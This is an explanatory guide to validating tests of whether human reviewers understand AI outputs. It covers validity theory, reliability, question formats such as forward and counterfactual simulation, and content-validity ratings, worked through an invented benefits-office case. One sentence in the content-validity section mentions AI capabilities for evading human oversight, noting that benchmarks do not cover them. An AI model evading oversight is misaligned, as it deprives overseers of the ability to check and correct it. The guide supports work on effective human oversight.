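# How to validate tests of whether human reviewers understand AI outputs

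## What does it mean to test whether a reviewer understands an AI output?

A reviewer is a person who rates, checks, approves or corrects an AI system's outputs. Companies and public bodies use reviewers in the hope that they will catch the system's mistakes before those mistakes affect people. Reviewers can hardly do that if they don't understand the outputs, so researchers and employers have begun to test reviewers' understanding, and some proposals for auditing AI systems include such tests.

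A comprehension measure is any procedure that scores how well a reviewer understands an output, the system behind it, or the reviewing task. It can be a quiz, a request to predict what the system will do next, or a batch of real work with known mistakes in it. Interpreting the score is harder than producing it. A reviewer who answers ten out of twelve questions correctly has shown that she can answer those ten questions. It takes separate evidence to show that she understands her work, or that her employer can safely let her do it. Psychologists call gathering that evidence validation.

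### Who the reviewers are, and what they have to understand

Reviewers do very different jobs. Some, called raters, compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Developers train the model on large numbers of these choices, so if raters keep misreading a certain kind of answer, their errors affect what the model learns.

Another is an official who oversees a system that helps to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of such systems when the Act classes them as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, an organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025).

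A software developer asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision) to fix a bug, then has to approve several hundred changed lines that she did not write.

These people need to understand the output, the system that produced it, and the instructions for reviewing it. For the output, they need to know what it claims and whether the evidence supports those claims. The rater has to see that a fluent answer about a drug gives the wrong dose. For the system, they need to know things like what information it uses and where it tends to fail. The official may need to know that a risk score is unreliable for applicants with short financial records. For the instructions, they need to know how to judge the output and what their approval means. Raters follow guidelines that may rank accuracy above politeness, and the developer has to know whether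 her approval means that she has read every line or only that the automatic checks passed.

The mix varies with the job. A rater can often judge an answer well while knowing almost nothing about how the model works. A working group at the seminar described two levels of oversight for systems that match applicants to jobs: reviewing individual matches and monitoring how the algorithm performs overall. It counted long-term discrimination among the risks that arise in the aggregate. A recruiter could understand every match she reviews and still not know that the system has been passing over older applicants for months.

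Another of the seminar's working groups suggested assessing oversight staff on their knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task. This list is close to the three categories above, except that it includes domain knowledge, which helps a reviewer understand an output but does not guarantee understanding. A cardiologist can know the heart thoroughly and still misread a badly laid-out summary. The list came out of discussion, and Langer and colleagues report no trial of any test based on it.

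*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "epistemic access" for an overseer's sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. For example, she may need to know what the system is doing, which risks it poses, how she can intervene and what effect each intervention would have. In some settings, she also needs to know social or cultural norms. She may be unsure or even ignorant about some things as long as she knows enough to meet her objectives. On this view, a test of understanding always needs a stated purpose, because how much the overseer has to know depends on what she is trying to achieve.

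### What understanding should not be confused with

Confidence is one of four things that are related to understanding and affect test scores or get mistaken for understanding in conversation. Self-rated understanding, which is how well people say they understand, can differ from tested understanding, which they show through answers or actions that someone can score as right or wrong.

Trust, the willingness to rely on a system, is also different from understanding. Summarizing earlier research, Sterz and colleagues report that some people rely on automated output and miss its mistakes, while others trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate output. People can trust a system highly because they know it well or because they have never looked at it closely.

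General ability can inflate scores on a test of understanding, because quick readers with large vocabularies do well on almost any written test, even on subjects they have barely studied.

The most important concept to distinguish from understanding here is reviewing performance, meaning how many errors a person catches and how many correct outputs she leaves alone. Understanding should improve performance, but other things affect it too. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, causal power (such as a working stop button), self-control and fitting intentions. They give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That person might get full marks on a test about the vehicles and still miss an emergency. Conversely, a reviewer who rejects everything will stop every error without understanding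 any of the outputs.

### An invented example: summaries of benefit claims

In a simple, made-up case, a regional office pays housing support. Each claim comes with a file of about forty pages, containing an application form, payslips, a tenancy agreement, letters and sometimes a doctor's note. An AI system writes a one-page summary of the file. A staff member checks the summary against the file and approves it, corrects it or sends it back. A second official then decides the claim based on the approved summary.

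Reviewers can find some errors, such as a wrong date of birth, with patience alone, but finding others takes understanding. Suppose a summary puts a household's income at £1,900 a month, including £400 from the wage of an adult son who moved out in March. Both figures are in the file, so to find the error the reviewer has to understand that the son's wage no longer counts.

This job involves all three objects of understanding. The output is the summary, including what it gets right and wrong. The system reads typed pages well but often skips handwritten notes, so a reviewer who knows this will look at the notes first. Under the instructions, staff correct facts but leave clumsy wording alone, and they send a summary back if it omits a whole document.

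The office has written a 12-question test, with one point per question, and intends the score to show who understands the task. This is a bespoke test, meaning one written for a single study, system or reviewing job. The alternative is an established instrument, meaning a published test or scale with validation evidence from earlier samples.

### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score, so each use of a score needs its own evidence. If the office sends low scorers on a training course, it needs evidence that they gain from the course. If it bars low scorers from reviewing, it needs evidence that they miss more errors than their colleagues do. Even with the same questions and scores, the first use could be sound and the second indefensible.

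In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists commonly defined validity as the correlation between a test score and some outside measure. That worked for a test that selected machine operators but poorly for a test of anxiety, because no outside measure was equivalent to anxiety. A committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) worked on the problem from 1950 to 1954 and set out four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained construct validity, the new and least familiar type, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which became the founding paper of the field. Their central point was that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They also wrote that until the evidence is in, a user has no justification for basing final decisions about people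 on the scores, which may serve at best as suggestions to confirm by other means.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later combined the types of validity back into one. In his 1989 chapter "Validity", he treated every question about validity as a question about what scores mean and whether that meaning justifies acting on them. How well a test covers its content and how well it predicts outcomes became evidence for a single judgement. Messick also included the consequences of using a test in that judgement, and this part of his view remained controversial.

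Michael Kane's contribution, set out most fully in his 2006 chapter "Validation", was a procedure. The person who proposes a use writes down each step of reasoning from answers to decision, and then looks for the weakest one. For the benefits office the chain would run roughly as follows:

- The marking key is right, so a high score reflects correct answers.
- The 12 questions stand in fairly for all the questions the office might have asked.
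- People who do well on such questions also understand real case files.
- The office does better by acting on the scores than by ignoring them.

Strong evidence for one step does not support the others. For example, a carefully checked marking key does not help if the questions have little to do with case files.

The profession's agreed position is in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Their *History of the Standards* lists joint editions from 1966, 1974, 1985 and 1999. The current edition dates from 2014, and a revision is under way. In June, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the draft was on track for public comment in early autumn. AERA and NCME have also held joint sessions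 to hear members' views on the revision. One session was partly about workplace testing and credentialing, the area closest to tests for reviewers.

The 2014 edition follows Messick in treating validity as one concept, and it refers to types of evidence where older editions referred to types of validity. It is more cautious than Messick about consequences. If one group passes less often than another, that counts against the interpretation of the scores only when the difference comes from a fault in what the test measures. People still use the older names because they need short labels for the kinds of evidence.

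### Content, construct and predictive validity

Content validity is evidence that the questions cover what the reviewing task requires people to understand. According to Cronbach and Meehl, testers establish it mainly by deduction, defining the full range of possible questions and then sampling from it systematically. If nine of the office's 12 questions concern income and none concern handwritten notes or missing documents, the test neglects parts of the job, and adding questions helps only if they cover those parts. Tests of AI systems can have the same problem. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions against the AI Act's list of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. Capabilities central to loss of control, such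 as evading human oversight, had no coverage.

Construct validity is evidence that scores reflect understanding rather than, say, reading skill or confidence. A construct is an attribute, such as understanding, that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl held that testers need to study construct validity whenever no outside measure or list of questions fully defines the quality of interest, as is the case with understanding. The method resembles ordinary hypothesis testing. If the office's test measures understanding of the reviewing task, staff with a year's experience of case files should outscore new recruits, and scores should correlate more strongly with other signs of understanding than with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the test may be wrong, or the office's idea of what understanding involves may be.

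Their examples show how easily test scores can reflect something other than the skill being tested. One existing test was designed to measure how well students interpret data, but an analysis of its questions found that scores also depended heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question was about. A reviewer with the same cautious habit would lose marks on such a test for reasons unrelated to comprehension.

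Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to estimate roughly how much of the variation in test scores comes from something irrelevant. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable differences in scores come from something irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives 36% as a tentative lower limit for the relevant share. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more useful than just calling the test "valid".

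Predictive validity is evidence that test scores forecast a later outcome, called the criterion, which here is how well a person reviews. (When testers collect the score and the outcome at about the same time, the older term is concurrent validity.) The test does not have to resemble the work it predicts. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer uses a block test because the score may predict something he cares about, though he has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks. The benefits office could place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs and compare each reviewer's test score with the share of those errors the reviewer catches over the following three months.

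The criterion needs scrutiny too, because when it disagrees with the test score, either may be wrong. If the office used supervisors' ratings instead of seeded errors as the criterion, its test would partly predict which reviewers the supervisors like. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the early Binet intelligence scale won acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and that psychologists later trusted the test more than the teachers.

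A test can predict how well reviewers perform without measuring what it is meant to measure. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make this point about AI systems that judge people. A hiring system may accurately predict how long applicants will stay in a job, and the employer may read a low prediction as a lack of diligence, though people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The same reasoning applies to tests of reviewers. Suppose one branch of the benefits office gives staff twice as long per case. Its staff have more time to study for the test and more time to find errors, so scores predict performance across the whole office. Management concludes that the test measures the understanding that makes a good reviewer, and pays for coaching at the hurried branches. Scores there go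 up, but staff still miss errors because they have too little time per case.

### Reliability, and why it is not enough

Reliability is the consistency of scores across questions, occasions or scorers. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a guide from the Educational Testing Service, gives nearly the same definition, but with editions of the test in place of questions. The benefits office could check reliability by giving the same people the test again a week later, writing a second set of 12 questions, or having two managers mark any written answers separately. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter of AERA's 2014 *Standards*, treats chance differences between such versions, and differences between qualified markers, as measurement error.

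Consistency is easier to demonstrate than validity, but it does not prove validity. Suppose all 12 questions in the invented test come from the staff handbook and cover form numbers, how long to keep documents, and whom to telephone. Five staff members take the test twice and then review a batch of summaries with ten seeded errors.

| Reviewer | First score (of 12) | Second score (of 12) | Seeded errors found (of 10) |
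|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two sets of test scores correlate at about 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, so by that standard the test is highly reliable. But the correlation between the first score and errors found is exactly zero. Each person's distance from the average is 3, 2, 0, −2 and −3 on the test (average 8), and −1, 1, 0, 1 and −1 on errors found (average 6). Multiplying the pairs gives −3, 2, 0, −2 and 3, which sum to zero. Five people would be far too few for a real study, but the same pattern could hold for five hundred. The test consistently measures knowledge of the handbook, but it doesn't help predict who will catch errors in a summary.

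Agreement between markers can mislead in the same way. Caban describes AI evaluations that use simulated users who behave differently from real ones. A panel of judges may agree perfectly on how to score the resulting conversations, but their agreement shows only that they saw the same distorted material. Two managers at the benefits office who mark written answers against a faulty key would agree with each other just as well.

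An unreliable test is no better. If the second scores in the table had been unrelated to the first, the test would have measured little more than luck on the day, which can't predict how many errors someone will find three months later.

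## What kinds of question are used to test understanding?

The 12 handbook questions tested only the benefits staff's memory. The office could also ask staff to find, explain or correct a mistake, or to predict what the system will write. Each task gives evidence of a different ability.

Most research on such questions comes from explainable AI, a field whose researchers develop ways of showing people how an AI system reaches its outputs, and test people to find out whether the explanations work. In the seminar report *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) compare shallow knowledge of a system to what a driver knows about a car, and deep knowledge to what a mechanic knows. Which kind a person needs depends on her task. They also point to a model by Speith and colleagues, which divides understanding into six kinds of ability that studies can test: recognising, assessing, predicting,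 intervening, explaining and designing. The later ones tend to be harder, though not always. For example, someone might be able to explain how the summary system works and still know too little about housing support to assess a summary.

### Recall questions

One example of a recall question is "A summary leaves out the doctor's note. Do you approve it, correct it or send it back?" Under the office's instructions, the correct answer is to send it back. This question comes closest to recognising, which means knowing what a piece of information stands for.

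Recall questions are more useful for finding reviewers who aren't ready than for finding good ones. A reviewer who answers correctly knows the rule, but she could have learned it the night before, and she may still not notice when a note is missing from a forty-page file. The office learns more from a wrong answer, because a reviewer who doesn't know that she can send summaries back is unlikely to do it.

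Researchers often use comprehension questions to screen participants. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people recruited online three questions about the screen and the explanations. They then excluded about 300 people and kept 340, so their results describe only the roughly half who passed a simple check.

### Finding errors

Assessing means judging when an output is inadequate. To test it, the office could give a reviewer the file and the summary that lists the household's income as £1,900, then ask her to mark any errors and cite the page that proves each one. This format is the closest to the reviewer's job. If she marks the income and cites the letter about the son moving out, she has connected two documents that the system did not. If the test didn't ask for a page number, she might mark the figure just because it looked high.

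A reviewer who rejects every summary catches every error, so the score also has to count how many good summaries she accepts. On a test of 20 summaries, ten of them with a seeded error, she would catch 100% of the errors and accept 0% of the good summaries. Her average would be 50%, the same as she could expect from tossing a coin. The wording of the question also matters, because "Find the error" reveals that there is one, and nobody tells reviewers that at work.

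In some studies, people assess whole systems instead of single outputs. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise chose which of three image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) would be most accurate on new data. A person choosing at random would be right a third of the time, and a correct choice doesn't show that the person could tell when an individual label is wrong.

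### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the AI system will output for a new input. A question might read: "The typed tenancy agreement gives the rent as £700. A handwritten note from the landlord says that it rose to £750 in May. Which rent will the system's summary give?" The best answer is £700, because the system often skips handwriting. That answer earns the mark even though the summary would be wrong.

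Bin Rawshan and colleagues define the task formally. The input is a list of attributes, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the AI system turns it into an output, $\hat{y} = f_{AI}(x)$, which is either −1 or 1. A second program, $g_{XAI}$, produces a simplified explanation of the system. The person looks at the attributes, with or without the explanation, and gives her own estimate of the output:

$\check{y} = f_{AI}^{user}(x, g_{XAI})$

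Her accuracy over N questions is the share on which her estimate matches the system's output:

$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1(\check{y}_k = \hat{y}_k)$

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The formula does not include the true answer. *CoAX* (2026) uses nearly the same notation. It treats the ability to predict an AI system as a prerequisite for working well with it, and puts measuring this ability ahead of measuring whether people's final decisions are correct.

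The formula assumes only two possible outputs, but the office's system writes a page of text. The tester would have to choose one feature of the summary with a few possible values, such as the rent. If the system gives different answers on different runs, she could run the file several times and use the most common answer. She also has to hide the real output from the people taking the test, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did, because otherwise they could read off the answer.

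The easiest way to predict a system's answers without understanding it is to assume that they are right. If the system reports the correct rent in 80% of files, a reviewer who can read a tenancy agreement will score about 80% without knowing anything about the system. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) proposes asking people to predict several models of differing accuracy, which would separate their own skill at the task from their grasp of the model. In a preliminary study of mushrooms and wine, Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

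Even a reviewer who predicts well may have noticed only that handwritten facts go missing, without knowing why. That could be enough for her job, since it tells her which pages to check first. Prediction may be an unreasonable test for more complicated systems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, cites Lipton's objection that forward simulation is a fair measure only when a model is simple enough for a person to grasp. Nobody could predict every sentence of a summary, so a reviewer who can't may still understand the system well enough.

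### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, a person changes the input so that the output changes. The office could ask: "The summary leaves out the rent rise mentioned in the landlord's handwritten note. Change one thing about the file, but none of the facts, so that the system would probably include the rent rise." A good answer is to replace the note with a typed letter. This tests intervening, or working backwards from a result to a change that would produce it. A correct answer shows the reviewer knows which feature of the file affects the summary.

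In the notation above, the person sees an input and the system's output and produces a new input:

$\check{x}' = h_{CF}^{user}(x, \hat{y}, g_{XAI})$

The system then processes the changed input, giving $\hat{y}' = f_{AI}(\check{x}')$. The person succeeds if $\hat{y}' \neq \hat{y}$, and their accuracy is the share of questions they get right. Strict marking requires running every changed input through the system. Updating the system can make the old answer key wrong, both for these questions and for forward simulation.

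In their main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave 340 online participants 40 questions of each type about an AI system that classified either wines by their chemistry or mushrooms by their physical features. Some participants saw "weights", numbers that show how strongly each attribute pushes the output one way or the other. Others saw "rules" in the form of a decision tree, a chart that reaches an answer through a series of comparisons, and a third group saw a mixture. On the wine data, participants succeeded in changing the output in 43.6% of counterfactual questions with weights and 26.8% with rules. Forward simulation scores were higher, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of reasoning backwards. But part of the gap may come from guessing, because a blind guess between two outputs is right half the time, while a random change to a wine has no such fixed chance of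 working.

Some people also took a shortcut, repeating a change they had made on an earlier question. The researchers saw this in a preliminary study, in which 24 students thought aloud as they answered. They later built a computer model of how participants reason, and the simulated participants used this shortcut on about 43% of the counterfactual questions with rules. It was the least accurate strategy, but it can still earn marks if the same change works on several questions, so a tester should vary the questions. She should also limit the size of the change, because the accuracy formula gives full credit even for an enormous one. The researchers told the students to change a single attribute as little as possible.

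### Hase and Bansal's experiment

These tasks need careful design. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. In three previous studies, participants predicted outputs for the same inputs that the explanations covered, so an explanation could reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a popular tool that lists the features that mattered most for an output, also shows the output itself.

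Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. The students studied 16 examples with the correct label and the model's prediction, but no explanations.
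2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same inputs as in phase 2.

Hase and Bansal go slightly too far in attributing any improvement between the two rounds of prediction to the explanations alone. Studying the examples a second time could also help, and no group repeated the test without explanations.

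Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them. In an ordinary sample, the models were right on about 81% of film reviews and 83% of income records, so a student who could tell whether a review was favourable would have matched the model about four times in five. On the balanced inputs, that student would score 50%.

In their counterfactual test, unlike the one defined above, the researchers altered the inputs. Students saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. Half of the alterations left the output unchanged. This version is easier to run than one in which people invent their own changes, but it tests predicting more than intervening.

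The students gave 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. Before seeing explanations, they were right about 70% and 63% of the time, respectively. Of the five kinds of explanation, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points across both tests. A method that compares each input with a similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points across both kinds of data. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points, and no other result showed a clear improvement. Even these two results should be treated with caution, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons when they grouped results by type of data and another ten when they grouped them by type of test. If no explanation worked and the comparisons were independent, each set of ten would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passes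 the usual statistical threshold.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. On film reviews, the estimated difference in accuracy between a rating of 5 and a rating of 4 ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. A small link is therefore possible, but these results are a poor basis for replacing test questions with ratings.

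### Explaining in writing or aloud

Someone who marks the £1,900 as wrong may have done so for the wrong reason, so the office could ask her to explain the mistake in two or three sentences. A good answer would say that the figure includes £400 from a son who moved out in March and that the income should be £1,500. This tests explaining, which means giving the causes of something or describing how its parts work together.

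A trainee might still get by with a stock phrase, such as "income from non-residents does not count", which she can use whenever an income looks odd. Marking is also harder than for a recall question. Markers need an agreed list of what a good answer contains, and they may reward fluent writing. A reviewer who finds every error but writes badly would then lose marks for lacking a skill that her job may not require.

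An oral examination makes stock phrases less useful, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. She might take a summary the reviewer approved yesterday and ask how he checked the income, then what the summary should say if the son moved back in June. A reviewer who has understood the case will say that the son's wage counts again. The examiner can test in a few minutes whether the reviewer can assess, predict and explain.

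Oral exams take up an examiner's time for each reviewer, and different follow-up questions make scores hard to compare. Confidence or nerves may make a reviewer seem to understand more or less than they do. A helpful examiner can also lead someone to the answer without noticing. The office could reduce these problems by asking everyone the same opening questions and writing down in advance what earns a mark.

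### Repairing and extending the work

Repairing an output is a form of intervening. A reviewer asked to correct the summary might change £1,900 to £1,500 but leave the son in the list of people who live in the home, because she hasn't worked out what else his departure changes.

In an extension task, she builds on the output. For example, the tester might tell her, "A new payslip shows that the mother's wage has gone up by £150 a month. Update the household's income." The correct figure is £1,650, which is £1,900 minus £400 plus £150. Someone who overlooked the son will answer £2,050, so the tester can tell from that answer what she missed. The software developer who approves a coding agent's changes could similarly add a small feature to the new code.

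A person can complete such tasks by trial and error, without understanding, if the software flags wrong entries. She can also hand them to another AI system, as she can with written explanations, so the tester has to decide which tools to allow. A large extension begins to test design (specifying the parts of a whole system and how they work together), which few reviewers need to be able to do.

### Whether people can see the material

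Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested forward simulation both with the explanation on the screen and from memory. For mushrooms, people given rules were right 78.7% of the time when they could see the decision tree and 63.9% when they couldn't. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. For people given weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference.

The researchers conclude that rules are harder to remember than to read. The higher scores may also overstate what people understood. With careful reading but little grasp of the system, a person who can see the tree can start at the top, compare one number with one threshold and follow the branches to an answer.

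Hiding the material causes the opposite problem, because people can understand something and then forget it. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they couldn't consult while predicting.

Reviewers should have the same information during the test as they have on the job. The benefits reviewer works with the file in front of her, so she should have it during the test. If nothing on her screen at work reminds her that the system skips handwriting, the test should require her to remember it.

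### Multiple choice, open answers and guessing

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, and every marker gives the same score. But they also give reviewers help they won't have at work. For example, "Which of these is wrong: the income, the rent, the address or the date of birth?" narrows a page of possible errors to four. With an open question, such as "Is anything wrong with this summary?", reviewers have to search for errors themselves. They are less likely to get it right by guessing, but someone has to judge their answers.

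Testers can adjust multiple-choice scores for luck with the correction for guessing:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (options per question − 1)

Suppose the office's 12 questions have four options each. A reviewer knows eight answers and guesses the other four. On average, one guess in four is right, so she gets nine right and three wrong. Her corrected score is 9 − 3/3 = 8, the number she knew. Questions left blank count as neither right nor wrong.

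With two options, the correction is much larger. For mushrooms, accuracy with the tree in view falls from 78.7% to 57.4% (78.7 − 21.3), and accuracy from memory falls from 63.9% to 27.8%. The correction therefore reduces the score from memory from about four-fifths of the score with the tree in view to less than half of it.

The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. A reviewer who can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so she keeps some credit for partial knowledge. Someone with a firm but mistaken belief can score below zero. The correction also removes only the average effect of luck. A person who guesses on all 12 four-option questions can expect three right answers, but about one such person in 20 will get six or more. If everyone answers every question, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged but changes what a given score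 means.

A total score can also hide what a reviewer doesn't know. Two reviewers can each get eight answers right, even if one missed every question about predicting the system and the other missed only questions about form numbers. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing performance on each question rather than adding up the results, because some questions are harder to understand than others.

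### Which formats researchers use

Many explainable AI papers include no tests with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) has its main finding in its title. It also cites a narrower survey by Nauta and colleagues, which covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those papers evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

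When researchers do involve people, they often ask for opinions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who found that much of the literature measures satisfaction through questionnaires and interviews. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), studies that aim to tailor explanations to non-experts typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the system, or self-reported understanding and trust.

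Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers and list 25 that tested people's understanding and 22 that asked people to rate their own. Nine papers are on both lists. The choice of measure matters because explanations generally raised self-rated understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

Forward simulation was one of the most prominent tasks. Rong and colleagues also describe counterfactual simulation and several variants, such as predicting which of several inputs will get the highest score, naming the features a model uses, and saying how a change in one feature would affect the output. None of the common tasks they describe is an oral examination or requires people to explain a model in their own words.

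Even a well-chosen format can give an uninformative score. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. Most of the studies involved people and tasks that bore little resemblance to real users and real work. Most also lacked a baseline for comparison or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. Hase and Bansal's students, for example, scored about 70% on forward simulation before they had seen any explanations, so a similar score afterwards would not show that the explanations had helped.

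Finding errors is the task closest to reviewing, but Rong and colleagues put studies of people detecting a model's bugs and biases under usability rather than understanding. They put studies of people making decisions with an AI system's help under collaboration. An employer looking for questions to use with reviewers will therefore find many of the most relevant ones in studies that weren't designed to measure understanding.

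## How is a test built to cover what reviewers must understand?

An employer that borrowed every question from those studies could still leave most of its reviewers' work untested, so test builders start with the job and write the questions later. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012) describe the usual order in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*. The builder defines what the test should cover and divides it into parts, decides how difficult the questions should be, writes a pool of questions for each part, and sets each part's share of the test. Experts then judge the result.

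### Analysing the reviewing task

The first step is a task analysis, a detailed account of what people do in a job and what they need to know to do it. At the benefits office, an analyst would watch several reviewers check real summaries and ask them what they looked at and why. She would also collect approved summaries that later turned out to be wrong, because those errors show gaps in reviewers' understanding.

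She needs to watch because what people say about their checking makes it hard to tell how well they check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 members of the US public. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The survey didn't test whether their checks found anything. A benefits reviewer who says she checks every summary against the file may read all forty pages or only look up the income.

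The analyst then writes down what reviewers must know and be able to judge, in enough detail that the question writer knows what to put in the file. For example, "understands household income" is too vague to test, so the analyst might instead write "notices when a later document changes who lives in the home, and works out the effect on income."

Summaries that reviewers have misread are safer test material than summaries one manager finds hard to follow, because people may disagree about which ones are hard. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) had annotators rate 240 AI responses from a project on advice for maritime and military-style decisions. Their agreement on how well a response supported comprehension was about 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The figure is rough because few pairs of annotators rated the same responses,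 and the annotators were rating outputs rather than taking a test.

### Turning the list into a blueprint

A test blueprint sets how many questions cover each part of the job. To make one, the analyst could ask experienced staff to rate each ability from 1 to 5 on how often reviewers need it, and again on how much harm follows if they lack it. She then multiplies the two ratings for each ability. If the products add up to 60, a 12-question test has one question for every 5 points.

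| What the reviewer must be able to do | How often | Harm | Product | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact that a later document has changed | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Notice that the summary leaves out something important | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Predict which parts of a file the system will miss | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Accept a summary that is sound | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Choose between correcting a summary and sending it back | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

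The office's original handbook questions don't fit in any row.

Multiplying ratings is only a convention. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a rating of 2, and a rare error that could make a family homeless would score just 1 × 5 = 5. Staff should review the final numbers, change any that seem wrong, and record why. The blueprint is still useful when its numbers are rough, because anyone who disagrees can challenge a specific row.

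### Writing the questions

The first row needs four files in which the summary relies on an outdated document. One could be the claim that counts the wage of the son who moved out. The others should involve different facts, such as an old rent figure or a job that has ended. If all four involved a son who had moved out, the test would mostly measure whether reviewers remember to check for that one change.

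Nine of the 12 questions require a reviewer to compare a summary with a file. At ten minutes each, they would take an hour and a half. The office could save time by asking several questions about one file, but then a reviewer who misreads a single letter in that file would lose several marks. It could also cut each file to five pages, but that would remove most of the searching that makes the real job difficult.

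Someone who hasn't seen the answer key should work out every answer from the files, except for the two prediction questions, whose answers have to come from the system itself. Where that person's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the file may support more than one answer.

### Asking experts to rate the questions

Lawshe's content validity ratio turns experts' opinions of a question into a number. Each expert labels the question "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of N experts choose "essential", the ratio is:

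$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$

It ranges from −1, when nobody calls the question essential, to +1, when everybody does, and is zero when exactly half do. Suppose the office asks ten experts, some experienced reviewers and some officials who decide claims. Nine call the question about the son's wage essential, which gives (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. Six call a question about clumsy wording essential, which gives (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2.

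A majority of six out of ten is weak evidence of agreement. If every expert had tossed a coin, six or more would have voted "essential" about 38% of the time. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) uses the same reasoning to work out how many votes a question needs. With ten experts, coin tosses would produce nine or more votes about 1% of the time and eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so at the usual 5% limit a question needs nine. Wilson and colleagues' earlier spreadsheet method allowed eight, and Ayre and Scally showed that it gave one vote too few for every panel size they checked, from 5 to 40.

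This standard is strict for small panels. With five experts, all must agree. With ten, the office would have to drop a question that eight consider essential, even though experts don't vote at random. The office would do better to ask the other two for their reasons before dropping the question, since they may have noticed a flaw or may do a different part of the job.

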